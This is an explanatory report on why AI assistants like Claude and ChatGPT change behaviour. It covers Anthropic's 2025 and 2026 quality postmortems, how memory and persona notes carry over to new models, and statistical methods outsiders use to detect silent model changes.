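Of the seven hosting companies that Abraham and Bucknall studied, only Together AI disclosed the precision at which it served each model. It ran OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq (unrelated to Grok) served the same model at an undisclosed precision. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues warn in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) that a provider could quietly switch to a quantized, lower-precision version of a model to save money. But the real incidents they cite, at xAI and Anthropic, had other causes.

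### Anthropic's serving faults in 2025

In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Claude was giving worse answers. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reported that some suspected Anthropic of limiting quality to save computing power or secretly changing the model. In *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, published on 17 September 2025, Anthropic denied ever reducing quality because of demand or server load and attributed the problems to three overlapping infrastructure faults.

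| Fault | Models affected | Main period | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to early September | Worse answers |
| A faulty setting corrupted the choice of words | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers; errors in code |
| A compiler bug could remove the likeliest word | Haiku 3.5; probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests | Late August to 12 September | Unpredictable drops in quality |

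The first fault sent some short conversations to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 with a context window of 1 million tokens. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work between servers unintentionally sent more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

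The third fault involved the last step in writing each word. Claude's software keeps only the most likely tokens, enough to make up 99% or 99.9% of the total probability, and draws one of them at random. On Google's chips, some parts of this calculation used more precise numbers than others, so they could produce different results for which token was most likely, and the software sometimes dropped that token. Anthropic had added a workaround for one form of the problem in December 2024. In August 2025 it rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the cause. This exposed a separate bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens. In the earlier example, where a model follows "The harbour was" with "quiet" 73% of the time and "empty" 27%, dropping "quiet" would make it write "empty" every time.

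Anthropic switched to an exact method, which was a little less efficient. It warned that this method could include slightly different words near the probability cut-off, so even the fix may have changed a few answers.

### Why only some users noticed

Exposure to the faults depended on the model, the date and the service through which people used Claude. The routing fault never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service, and it affected less than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The other two faults did not affect those services. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the routing fault had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

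The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request reached a wrong server, follow-up messages usually went there too. Suppose 100 people each sent 20 messages in the worst hour. If every message had a separate 16% chance of being misrouted, about 97 people would have had at least one misrouted message, and the average would have been about three. If each conversation always stayed with its first server, 16 people would have had all 20 messages misrouted and the other 84 none. Anthropic's routing was closer to the second case, which helps explain why some users were sure that Claude had got worse while others saw nothing wrong.

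### Why the faults went undetected for weeks

The earliest complaints looked like normal variation in user feedback. Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, so they could not examine many of the bad answers. The compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on how many requests a server was processing together, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. When complaints surged on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's routine server change.

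Users learned about the faults in stages. Anthropic first acknowledged that Opus 4.1 had been worse for 56.5 hours in late August, in a notice that Willison (2025) reported on 30 August. On 9 September, five weeks after the first fault began, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of status notices, gave dates for the Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 problems.

Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, constant checks on the servers customers use, and better tools for investigating complaints. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who objected that the company seemed to lack unit tests, which check small pieces of code automatically, and planned to rely even more on evaluating the model's answers.

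### The Claude Code problems of 2026

After weeks of complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic published another postmortem in April 2026, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The API was unaffected.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium because long thinking could make the program appear frozen. It explained the change in a message inside the product, and users could switch back, but most kept the new default. Many users found the tool less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

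The second change was a bug that affected people who came back to long projects. On 26 March, Anthropic shipped a feature meant to delete Claude's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the software kept deleting it at every later turn. Claude could still see the work it had done but not its reasons for doing it, and became forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past human reviewers and several kinds of automated test, including unit tests, so Hearn's remedy alone would not have been enough. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

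The third change, on 16 April, added a line to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. Weeks of testing had found no harm. When Anthropic later removed lines one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop in performance for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company withdrew the line on 20 April. InfoQ (2026) describes a user who had separately blamed instructions to be brief for Claude's failure to reread source material, and who got better results with a workaround.

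The changes affected different users at different times, so they again looked like a general, erratic decline. The checks that Anthropic had promised in 2025 focused on its servers, but these faults were in the Claude Code app. Many employees were also using a different build of the app from the public one. Anthropic has since promised that more of them will use the public build, and that it will test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model. It rejected the charge that it had not been open with users, telling Fortune (2026) that it had documented the causes in full. It did so only after the fixes, and it had told users about only the first of the three changes when it made them.

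### When the model is the same but the assistant is not

Anthropic had faced similar complaints about Claude 3 in April 2024. Its employee Jason Clinton replied that the model was a fixed file and that every server ran the same software. "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen", he wrote (Willison, 2024). Clinton may have been right about Claude 3, since such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. But the later faults arose while the model files stayed the same, so an unchanged file does not show that users are mistaken.

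A provider can therefore truthfully say that it has not changed the model while users are right that its behaviour has changed. Willison (2026) wrote of Claude Code that the models "were not to blame" but that the complaints were "grounded in real problems". In early April 2026, a programmer who left a session open over a long lunch could have returned to find that the assistant kept forgetting why it had made its last edit, even though the model's weights had not changed.

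## Memory, and what carries over to a new version

A chat model does not itself remember earlier messages. Whatever an assistant seems to remember about a novel is text that the provider's software has stored and adds to the model's input. When the provider replaces the model, that text usually survives and is passed to the new one. It contains the plot and the novelist's stated preferences, but much less of what made the old model good to work with.

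### How stored context reaches the model

The model receives the whole current conversation until the conversation fills the context window. In February 2026 OpenAI set ChatGPT's window at 256,000 tokens for users who select the Thinking option, half of it for input. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists 1 million tokens for the newest Claude models, 500,000 for several older ones and 200,000, or about 500 pages, for the rest. At that rate, a novelist who exchanges ten pages a day with the assistant uses about 4,000 tokens. The conversation would reach ChatGPT's input limit after 32 days, fill a 200,000-token window after 50 and fill a 1-million-token window after 250.

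When a conversation approaches the limit, Claude summarises the earlier messages to make room. Anthropic keeps the full history so that Claude can still consult it, but Claude no longer receives all of it with every message. A summary may record that chapter nine ends with a quarrel between the brothers but leave out the lines that made the quarrel funny. This summarising works only on paid plans with code execution enabled.

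Saved memories are notes that the app can add to any conversation. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes an older system that keeps a list of separate items and a newer one that continually updates a broader summary. ChatGPT does not retain every detail, and what it derives from past chats can change as the software updates its estimate of what is useful. In October 2025 OpenAI began ranking saved memories automatically, partly by how recent a detail is and how often the user discusses the topic. A subplot that the novelist has left alone for three months could therefore drop in the ranking just before the novelist returns to it. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* advises people to explicitly save anything they want ChatGPT always to keep in mind.

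Claude saves its memories as separate topics, which users can read and edit. By default it leaves out sensitive subjects such as health, religion and politics, and it never saves criminal history or immigration status, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Someone writing a memoir about an illness would have to change a setting before Claude would remember the illness, while notes for a memoir about a prison sentence would have to be kept elsewhere, such as in a project file.

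Claude uses retrieval to search past chats and large collections of project files, so it receives only the passages that seem relevant. This works well for a question with a short answer, such as the colour of the sister's coat, but less well for one about the whole book, such as whether the narrator has grown more bitter since chapter two, because the evidence is spread across hundreds of small passages. Claude can search either the chats outside projects or those within a single project, so a novelist who began the book in ordinary chats and later opened a project can't search the early conversations from inside it.

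Custom instructions are text that the user writes and the app applies to every chat. They carry over with the least loss because the software does not rewrite them or select from them, but they are short. In July 2026 OpenAI raised the limit on most paid plans from 1,500 to 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. Since November 2025, edits have also taken effect immediately in existing conversations, so a novelist who asks for brisker answers at work may also get brisker prose in the next chapter.

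### Why the same notes produce a different collaborator

A saved note that describes the narrator's humour as dry leaves open how often to joke, whether to joke at a funeral and when to end the scene. These choices depend on the probabilities that the model's weights give to each possible next word. One model might write a dry remark in every paragraph and another might write one per page, and both would be following the note. Similarly, a user can use a note to ask for blunt criticism, but the judgement needed to recognise that a scene starts too late depends largely on the model's weights.

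Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, tested how well stored context carries an assistant's behaviour to a new model. They describe an assistant as a combination of a model, stored context, and a task and prompt format. A change of model replaces only the model and leaves the rest as it was. They count a difference in behaviour as drift only if it is larger than the difference between two runs of the same model.

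The stored context described an office assistant with four principles, one of which was that rules are not negotiable, and three memories of resisting pressure to cut corners. Kang and colleagues loaded this context into three open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) from different developers. In each run, they asked the assistant how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, gave it a decision to make, and then challenged its answer.

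Across 5,760 runs in 12 regulated fields, some model switches significantly changed the assistant's decisions, while others did not. Every model had generated a promise to follow the rules. The stored context made one model much more compliant but had a negligible effect on the other two.

The experiment swapped between unrelated models and tested compliance with workplace rules. Two successive versions from one provider may behave more alike, and writing fiction is a different task. But the experiment shows that the same notes can strongly affect one model and barely affect another.

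In *What to expect when models change*, a help page for ChatGPT users, OpenAI says that prior conversations can carry over to newer models, including background the user has shared. It adds that "tone or style may change" but that the retained context helps the conversation stay attentive and grounded. The claim about conversations is accurate but incomplete. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.2 from ChatGPT on 12 June 2026, for example, existing conversations continued automatically on GPT-5.5.

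The warning about tone is probably too narrow. The assistants that Kang and colleagues tested differed in their decisions, which matter more than their tone. A novelist's new model could have every character's name in its memory, write in a similar voice and still give worse advice about which scene to cut.

A new model may also make better use of the same notes. According to OpenAI's release notes, the update to GPT-5.5 Instant on 24 June 2026 improved the model's ability to carry context across a conversation and to follow requests with several requirements. Such improvements can still cause problems. If a novelist exaggerated an instruction because the old model only partly followed it, a model that follows it fully could overdo the effect.

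### Tests of whether a persona survives

People who want to keep an assistant's manner sometimes ask it to describe itself, then give the description to its successor. In *Issue with custom GPT model performance*, an unconfirmed report on OpenAI's forum, a user describes asking the assistant in one conversation to write a "referral message" introducing the user to the next. The user found each new conversation a little different, then noticed a sudden change within the fourth between 3 and 4 July 2025.

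*The Quine Test* (Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman, 2026) measured how well such self-descriptions work. The researchers gave ten models from nine labs 110 choices between two short options, such as a rounded or an exact figure for a headline. Each model then wrote a description of itself, which the researchers placed in other models' system prompts. They scored how closely those models' choices matched the choices of the model that wrote the description, on a scale where 1 means identical.

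| Comparison with the author's choices | Score |
|---|---|
| A fresh copy of the same model | 0.979 |
| The same model after reading its own self-description | 0.918 |
| An unrelated model with no description | About 0.89 |
| Another model with a list of the author's answers | 0.955 to 0.960 |

On average, the self-descriptions did not improve the match in other models at any length from 100 to 2,000 words, and some made it worse. When GLM-4.5-Air received DeepSeek-V3's self-description, its score fell from 0.886 to 0.831.

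Explicit rules did much better in a separate test, for which Babu and colleagues wrote preference policies of about 150 words each. The policy text raised the match between two models by 0.198, and a self-description written by a model following the policy raised it by 0.185. So a model can pass on preferences that someone has spelled out for it, but the self-descriptions failed to convey those it had acquired in training.

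The list of answers worked well only because it covered the test questions themselves. Lists of the author's answers to other questions gave no improvement on average. The receiving models copied the choices they were given but did not infer the taste behind them. A few sample pages may therefore not convey a whole style, although choosing between two phrases is very different from writing prose, and a page of fiction contains far more information than a single choice.

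Persona prompts have a similar limit. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that ask a model to answer as a particular kind of person, using 57 attributes and seven pairs of small open models. They found the effects predictable, but what they had learned from one pair of models often predicted another pair's behaviour no better than measurements of the new pair alone. A persona prompt that the novelist has refined on one version therefore needs to be tested again on the next.

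Where the instructions are placed also matters. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) studied assistants that run for long periods and found that system-level instructions kept a persona robust. After the researchers removed those instructions, the conversation history sometimes sustained the persona and sometimes undermined it. The assistant could also seem to recover in conversation without regaining its assigned identity. An old chat is therefore an unreliable place to keep a project's rules. For most app users, the nearest equivalent to system-level instructions is custom or project instructions.

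Users of AI companions have tried many of these methods. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) records people carrying character summaries, chat logs, personality prompts and memory snapshots to other services. In *Large Language Lovers* (2026), an interview study, seven participants tried to bring back their companion's personality after an update by repeating familiar phrases. One participant who had copied a companion from ChatGPT to Grok reported that it still said the same things but was "maybe a little less poetic". These are users' impressions, and the phrases may have worked partly because people hoped to find the old personality.

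### When providers change or lose stored context

Providers redesign memory features as well as models. On 4 June 2026, OpenAI introduced self-updating memory in ChatGPT, first for Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States. It said the new system would reduce stale and contradictory memories, and it notified users in the app when the feature reached them. OpenAI said it would extend the update to Free and Go users and to other countries over the next few weeks. Users could go back to the old list of saved memories.

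Anthropic also changed Claude's memory, announcing in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* that Claude would save topics during a chat instead of summarising conversations afterwards. The older system refreshed its summary every 24 hours, so a new conversation could start with the previous day's version of a story's plot.

Faults have also removed stored context without warning. Some ChatGPT users lost their saved memories on 6 November 2025, the date given in IsDown's copy of the status notice, *Issues with ChatGPT Memory* (2025). OpenAI restored some of the memories in stages and warned that people who had created memories during the incident might still see gaps. In its final notice, OpenAI reported that the affected services had fully recovered but did not mention the gaps. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT memories are disappearing for some users* advised paying subscribers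 to copy their memories into a document. ChatGPT had no bulk import, so users would have to enter each memory by hand to restore it.

From 18 to 22 February 2026, many Gemini users found their list of past chats empty or incomplete. Google's *Incident affecting Gemini* (2026) attributes this to an internal job that deleted conversation metadata, the records the app used to list the chats. Users could still read the text of their chats on their account's activity page, and Google later restored the list from backups.

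Anthropic disabled automatic conversation summaries on claude.ai for about five hours on 5 February 2026, according to IsDown's *Conversation compaction temporarily disabled on claude.ai* (2026). Pingoru's *Elevated ChatGPT conversation errors affecting Plus, Pro, Business, and Edu users* (2026) dates another incident to 4 August. During those errors, OpenAI warned that the app might not save some conversation turns. A novelist using ChatGPT that day could have lost a revision but kept the rest of the chapter.

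In *Bug Report*, a post on Google's developer forum, an AI Studio user reported that chats had disappeared in late 2025, along with the matching files in Google Drive. The report is unconfirmed, but if it is accurate, a second copy in the same company's storage did not protect the chats.

Users can also lose a tool they have built a project on. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT to which users give their own instructions. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community, lists them among the ways members tried to preserve a companion. On 11 September 2026, OpenAI announced plans to retire custom GPTs and offer a way to move them to plugins. It gave no single retirement date, but advised people to identify the custom GPTs they relied on and to test the plugin versions when migration became available.

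### What users can do, and how far it works

A written project guide is the easiest protection and has the best evidence for it. It should state rules directly, since the 150-word policies carried over between models and the self-portraits did not. Its format matters too. Kang and colleagues cite an experiment by Goyal and Ray in which notes with fixed fields worked reliably after a model upgrade, while compressed free-form notes shifted accuracy by 9 to 13 percentage points, up or down depending on which model replaced which. For a novel, this favours a character sheet with the same headings for every character over a paragraph the assistant has written about the cast.

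Sample passages show the new model things that rules can't easily express, such as the length of a pause before a joke. They probably work best when they resemble the scenes still to be written, since a tender reunion is unlikely to teach the model how fights are written in this book. Samples also take up space in the context window, so two or three well-chosen pages may be more useful than the whole manuscript.

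Exports preserve text in case the provider loses it or the user changes services. Claude's data exports include its memories, and Anthropic offers an experimental tool for moving memories between assistants. An export does not preserve the model's behaviour, and a new assistant may load only part of a large archive. In Claude's memory settings, "Pause memory" keeps the existing notes, while "Reset memory" permanently deletes all of them, including those for projects.

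Fixed test prompts show whether the assistant has changed, though they can't restore it. The novelist should run each prompt several times before any change, both with and without memory, and keep the answers with the date, model name and settings. ChatGPT offers temporary chats that ignore memories and custom instructions, and Claude lets users turn memory off before the first message of a chat. If the answers without memory have changed, the cause is probably the model or the provider's software. If only the answers with memory have changed, the cause is more likely the stored context. A proper statistical comparison takes many more answers.

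A pinned API snapshot can remain available after a lab removes the model from its app. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but did not change the API at that time. But the API does not supply ChatGPT's system prompt, memories or project files. The novelist would have to replace them, and the same weights may sound different without them.

Running an open-weight model independently gives the novelist the most control. No provider can retrain the downloaded copy, route messages away from it or withdraw it, and the novelist decides when to change the instructions and software. But large models need expensive hardware, and the main models behind ChatGPT and Claude can't be downloaded. A novelist who has spent seven months with one of those assistants would have to accept one large change to avoid later ones, so this option makes most sense at the start of a book.

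### The novelist's case

Before the model changes, the novelist can save five kinds of material and use each to test the new version the next day. The last column is a judgement of how much new instructions could help, based on the experiments above and on which layer controls each behaviour.

| Save before the change | Test the day after | What instructions can probably fix |
|---|---|---|
| Character sheets, a timeline and a list of abandoned subplots | Ask for the sister's name and who knows the family secret | Nearly everything, if the notes are complete |
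| Rules on tense, viewpoint, length and format | Request the same half-page scene as before | Most differences |
| Accepted passages, each with its first draft and the novelist's edits | Ask for a revision of an old draft and compare it with the accepted version | Vocabulary and sentence length, but less of the rhythm and comic timing |
| A weak scene and the criticism that helped to repair it | Submit the scene again without the criticism | How blunt the model is, but probably not which faults it notices |
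| A violent scene that the old version agreed to write | Send the same request | Very little, if a separate filter blocks it |

The novelist can learn more by comparing drafts from the two versions than by asking the new model whether it can continue in the same style. The model will probably agree, as every model in the compliance experiment did. The comparison is especially informative if the reader doesn't know which version wrote which draft. *A Heterogeneous Temporal Memory Governance Framework for Long-Term LLM Persona Consistency* (2026) switched models during 183 rounds of conversation while an external memory stored the persona. Human raters then graded anonymised samples from A to E for reasonableness, consistency of tone and continuity of persona. A friend who has read the earlier chapters could grade six unlabelled pages in the same way.

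How much of this the novelist can do depends on how long the old model stays available. OpenAI generally keeps a model in ChatGPT for 90 days after releasing its successor. When GPT-5.5 Instant arrived on 5 May 2026, paying users could keep GPT-5.3 Instant for three months, long enough to compare the two or finish a difficult chapter. But OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant itself on 28 May and 24 June, and announced no such overlap with the earlier versions. Because a silent update leaves no time to save this material, the novelist needs to save it regularly, perhaps at the end of each chapter.

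If the facts are wrong the day after the update, the novelist should check the saved memories and project files before rewriting any prompts. If the facts are right but the jokes come too often, the novelist could try adding a rule and a sample passage. If the rhythm is still wrong after several attempts, more instructions are unlikely to help. The novelist could then use the new model to check continuity and draft outlines, and write the narrator's lines without it.

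## Detecting from outside that a model has changed

People outside a lab have two main kinds of evidence that a model has changed: user reports and statistical tests of its output. User reports usually come first and cost nothing, but they can have causes other than an update.

### What a user's report can show

The AI Downside's *'Gotten Lazy'* (2026) collected Reddit posts from late August 2026 complaining that several AI services had got worse. A three-year user of the search assistant Perplexity wrote that its answers had "gotten way shorter". Another user said Perplexity now struggled with modest spreadsheets. A developer found DeepSeek's model "nerfed" through another company's software but still good through DeepSeek's own API. The AI Downside cites no changelog entry or company statement that would explain these complaints, and it warns that about two days of forum posts are not a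 survey.

Chance alone can produce many complaints that a model has got worse. Suppose 10 million people use an unchanged assistant every day, and one in 100,000 of them happens to get a run of bad answers and posts about it. That would produce 100 complaints a day.

The user's tasks may also have become harder. A novelist's thirtieth chapter has to agree with the 29 before it, so the same assistant will probably make more mistakes in it. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compared models trained on earlier prompts with models trained on prompts like the ones in the test. The models trained on earlier prompts lost more often the more users' prompts had changed, and both the change and the losses grew over the months. A model can therefore become less suited to what people ask of it while its weights stay the same.

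Users' expectations change too. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that a declining product and rising standards lead to the same complaints. To separate them, it used 1,260,967 votes on unchanged models, cast from May 2023 to August 2024 by people who did not know which model they were judging. It concluded that the voters' standards had risen. These voters differ from people who have worked with one assistant for months, but there is no obvious reason why long-term users' standards would not rise as well.

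Complaints also prompt more complaints. Someone who reads that Perplexity has become lazy may judge its next short answer more critically, so 50 posts that follow a popular one are not 50 independent observations.

A wave of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a model has changed. Suppose a provider silently changes its model in 100 weeks out of 1,000, and complaints surge in 60 of those weeks and, for the reasons above, in 270 of the other 900. Then 60 of the 330 surges coincide with a change, so a surge should raise an outsider's estimate of the probability that the model changed that week from 10% to only 18%.

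Some reports deserve more weight. In 2025, some Claude users received English answers containing Thai characters, which neither harder tasks nor rising standards can explain. The DeepSeek complaint is better evidence than a general sense of decline, because the developer compared two routes to the same model at about the same time. The developer's expectations can't account for the difference, although the other company's software might, for example by adding its own instructions. The Perplexity user's complaint would be easy to check by counting the words in saved answers from July.

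### Comparing two sets of answers

Instead of relying on memory, a user can run a statistical test on two samples of answers to the same prompts, such as one from March and one from October. Let *P* be the probabilities with which the model gave each possible answer in March, and *Q* the same for October. The test calculates how likely samples that differ at least this much would be if *P* = *Q*.

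Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied this idea to language models. Their test measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which both have the same token. It then combines three averages:

*D* = (average similarity within March) + (average similarity within October) − 2 × (average similarity between March and October)

If nothing has changed, an answer from March should match an October answer about as closely as it matches another March answer, so *D* should be close to 0. If answers from the same month match at 12 positions on average but answers from different months match at only 9, *D* is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6.

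In their main simulations, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 short extracts from Wikipedia in five languages. With ten answers per prompt, the test caught a typical alteration, such as quantization or a hidden watermark, 77.4% of the time. It could also detect extra training on computer code, even though the extracts had nothing to do with code. A tester therefore doesn't have to guess which subject an update covered.

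They also tested 31 commercial endpoints, which are API addresses where a provider serves a named model. Each offered one of four Llama models, whose weights Meta had published. In summer 2024, 11 of the 31 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the published weights. Some differed from the original more than a completely different model would have.

Other researchers got weaker results with the same test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that it detected quantized versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually close to 5%, which is its false alarm rate when nothing has changed. The paper also found large distances between separate copies of the same model, even at a reputable host. Testers therefore need to compare the model with itself, in a null test, before treating a difference as a sign of an update.

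One of Gao and colleagues' audits cost less than a dollar. But an audit shows only whether the model differs from an earlier sample, so finding out when it changed requires repeated audits, each of which adds to the cost.

### Log probability tracking

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a much cheaper way to detect changes, using log probabilities. A log probability is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to a token. Some APIs return the log probabilities of the most likely candidates, usually 5 to 20, with each token, so one request yields several precise numbers as well as the token itself.

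Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. The log probabilities vary slightly between requests, for the same reasons that answers vary at temperature 0. Over two weeks of requests to GPT-4.1, each token's log probability fluctuated around a steady average, so the researchers repeat the request and compare averages. If a token is missing from a reply, they give it the lowest value in that reply, since its true value can't be higher.

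The measure of change, *S*, is the average absolute difference between the two sets of means:

*S* = (1/*n*) × Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

Here *a*ᵢ is token *i*'s average log probability on the first date, *b*ᵢ is its average on the second, and *n* is the number of tokens. An invented example has three tokens:

| Token | Average in March | Average in October | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.52 | −0.62 | 0.10 |
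| B | −1.20 | −1.10 | 0.10 |
| C | −2.30 | −2.60 | 0.30 |

The differences add up to 0.50, so *S* is about 0.17. Whether that is large depends on how much the values vary between requests on the same day. A permutation test checks this by pooling the replies from both dates, splitting them at random into two new groups and calculating *S* again. If the model hasn't changed, the dates are arbitrary labels, and the shuffled groups should often differ as much as the original ones.

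Suppose the tester made three requests on each date and got values for token A of −0.51, −0.52 and −0.53 in March, then −0.61, −0.62 and −0.63 in October. Six values can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways. Only two of these divisions, the actual one and the same one with the dates swapped, give averages at least 0.10 apart, so the *p*-value is 2/20, or 0.10. Suppose instead that the values were −0.32, −0.52 and −0.72 in March and −0.42, −0.62 and −0.82 in October. The averages are the same, but 14 of the 20 divisions give a difference of at least 0.10, so the *p*-value is 0.70 and the tester has no reason to suspect a change.

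With three requests per date, the *p*-value can't fall below 0.10, however clear the change. Chauvin and colleagues used ten per date, which allows 184,756 divisions. Software tries a random selection of them.

To compare methods, the researchers altered five small open models in 290 known ways. They made each altered version by training a model on 1 to 512 extra examples, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise. They scored each method by its AUC, which is the probability that it rates a changed model as more different from the original than an unchanged copy. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

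| Method | Prompts | AUC | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra questions from a standard exam | 100 | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 25 | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log probability tracking | 1 | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The saving is clear, but log probability tracking's lead in accuracy over the algebra questions is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.864 to 0.958 for tracking and 0.802 to 0.944 for the questions). Tracking was better at finding very small changes, and could detect a model that had trained on one extra example. All three methods had trouble with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that makes much smaller changes to a model.

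### Suspected changes at 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues then sent "x" every hour to 189 endpoints run by ten providers, for more than four months in 2025. An hourly test with a 5% false alarm rate would produce about 438 false alarms per endpoint per year, so they needed a strict rule. They compared each day's 24 replies with the previous 24 and reported a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The *S* of 0.17 in the example above would not have been reported as a change, even with a tiny *p*-value.

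They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. They watched some endpoints longer than others, so the table gives the total observation time in endpoint-years.

| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoint-years | Changes per endpoint-year | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 13.0 | 0.8 | 71 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 14 |
| Nebius | 7 | 8.2 | 0.9 | 36 |
| Lambda | 6 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 18 |
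| Azure | 2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 4 |
| xAI | 1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 14 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1 |
| All | 37 | 42.8 | 0.86 | 189 |

If changes arrived independently at the average rate, a seven-month project would have about a 39% chance of meeting at least one. At Fireworks' rate, the chance would be about 72%. OpenAI had no detected changes, which is encouraging for people who pin a model, and the endpoints without a detected change included the dated snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06. But on the same assumptions, 6.9 endpoint-years without a detected change are still consistent with a true rate of about 0.4 changes a year. DeepSeek also had none, but it was observed for little more than a month at one endpoint, so the result is almost no evidence of stability.

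Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 suspected changes, partly because OpenAI and xAI ran only 33 of the 189 endpoints. Still, fixed public weights did not guarantee stable service. Fireworks' endpoint for DeepSeek's V3-0324, a single dated release, had three suspected changes between June and December.

No provider confirmed any of the changes. The researchers wrote to some providers in June and July 2025 about earlier detections. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it made changes regularly. Some of the detected changes may not have mattered to users. At one Chutes endpoint the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which probably means a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that converts text into tokens. Two of the 37 detections were repeats, because the same change appeared at a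 free endpoint and its paid equivalent.

Many endpoints don't return log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues could reach 710 endpoints through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, and 164 of them (23%) returned log probabilities. Providers can also restrict access without warning. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models called through OpenRouter, which made the one-token method more expensive there.

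### Prompts on which two tokens nearly tie

A later method by the same group, B3IT, needs only the words that an API returns. It relies on prompts for which two or more tokens are almost tied as the model's first choice. Chauvin and colleagues call these prompts border inputs in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*.

Low temperature makes such prompts very sensitive. Suppose that after "The harbour was" a model gives "quiet" and "empty" the same score, 2.00, and so writes each half the time. An update then raises the score for "quiet" to 2.05. At a temperature of 1, the model writes "quiet" 51% of the time, and detecting the difference would take thousands of answers. At a temperature of 0.01, the software divides the gap of 0.05 by 0.01 before it calculates the probabilities, which makes "quiet" e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as "empty". The model then writes "quiet" more than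 99% of the time, so a few answers are enough to reveal the change.

On most prompts, one token clearly leads. If "quiet" starts with a score of 2 and "empty" with 1, the model writes "quiet" every time at low temperature, both before and after the update. Chauvin and colleagues proved that as the temperature approaches zero, a small change becomes almost impossible to detect when one token leads, and extremely easy to detect when at least two are tied for the highest score.

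Exact ties should be very rare, but computers round numbers, and the rounding varies with the load on the server. The researchers could therefore find border inputs by trial and error. They sent very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and kept those that produced more than one answer. They then collected 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a reference, and later compared three new answers to each with that reference.

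Using several prompts reduces false alarms. If a model still writes two tokens equally often, it will give the same one three times in a row 25% of the time. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%.

In tests on altered open models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing about $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, even at temperature 0, reached 0.61 at a similar cost and 0.88 at $67 a year.

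The group looked for border inputs on 131 inexpensive commercial endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers. It found at least one on 78% of the endpoints, though some required paying for extra reasoning tokens. Border inputs for one model were little help in finding those for another, so each model needs its own search. The method failed at two Amazon Bedrock endpoints because the API hid the model's reasoning, including the first token.

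In the live monitoring, which was smaller, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint-year, nearly three times the average in the log probability study. The two rates are hard to compare because the endpoints, alarm rules and observation periods all differed.

One of the eight detections has a documented cause. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, which has twice as many parameters, and recorded the redirection in its public changelog. The match is good evidence that B3IT works, but it also shows that a detected change is not necessarily silent. To find out whether users were told, someone still has to compare the date of the detection with the provider's announcements.

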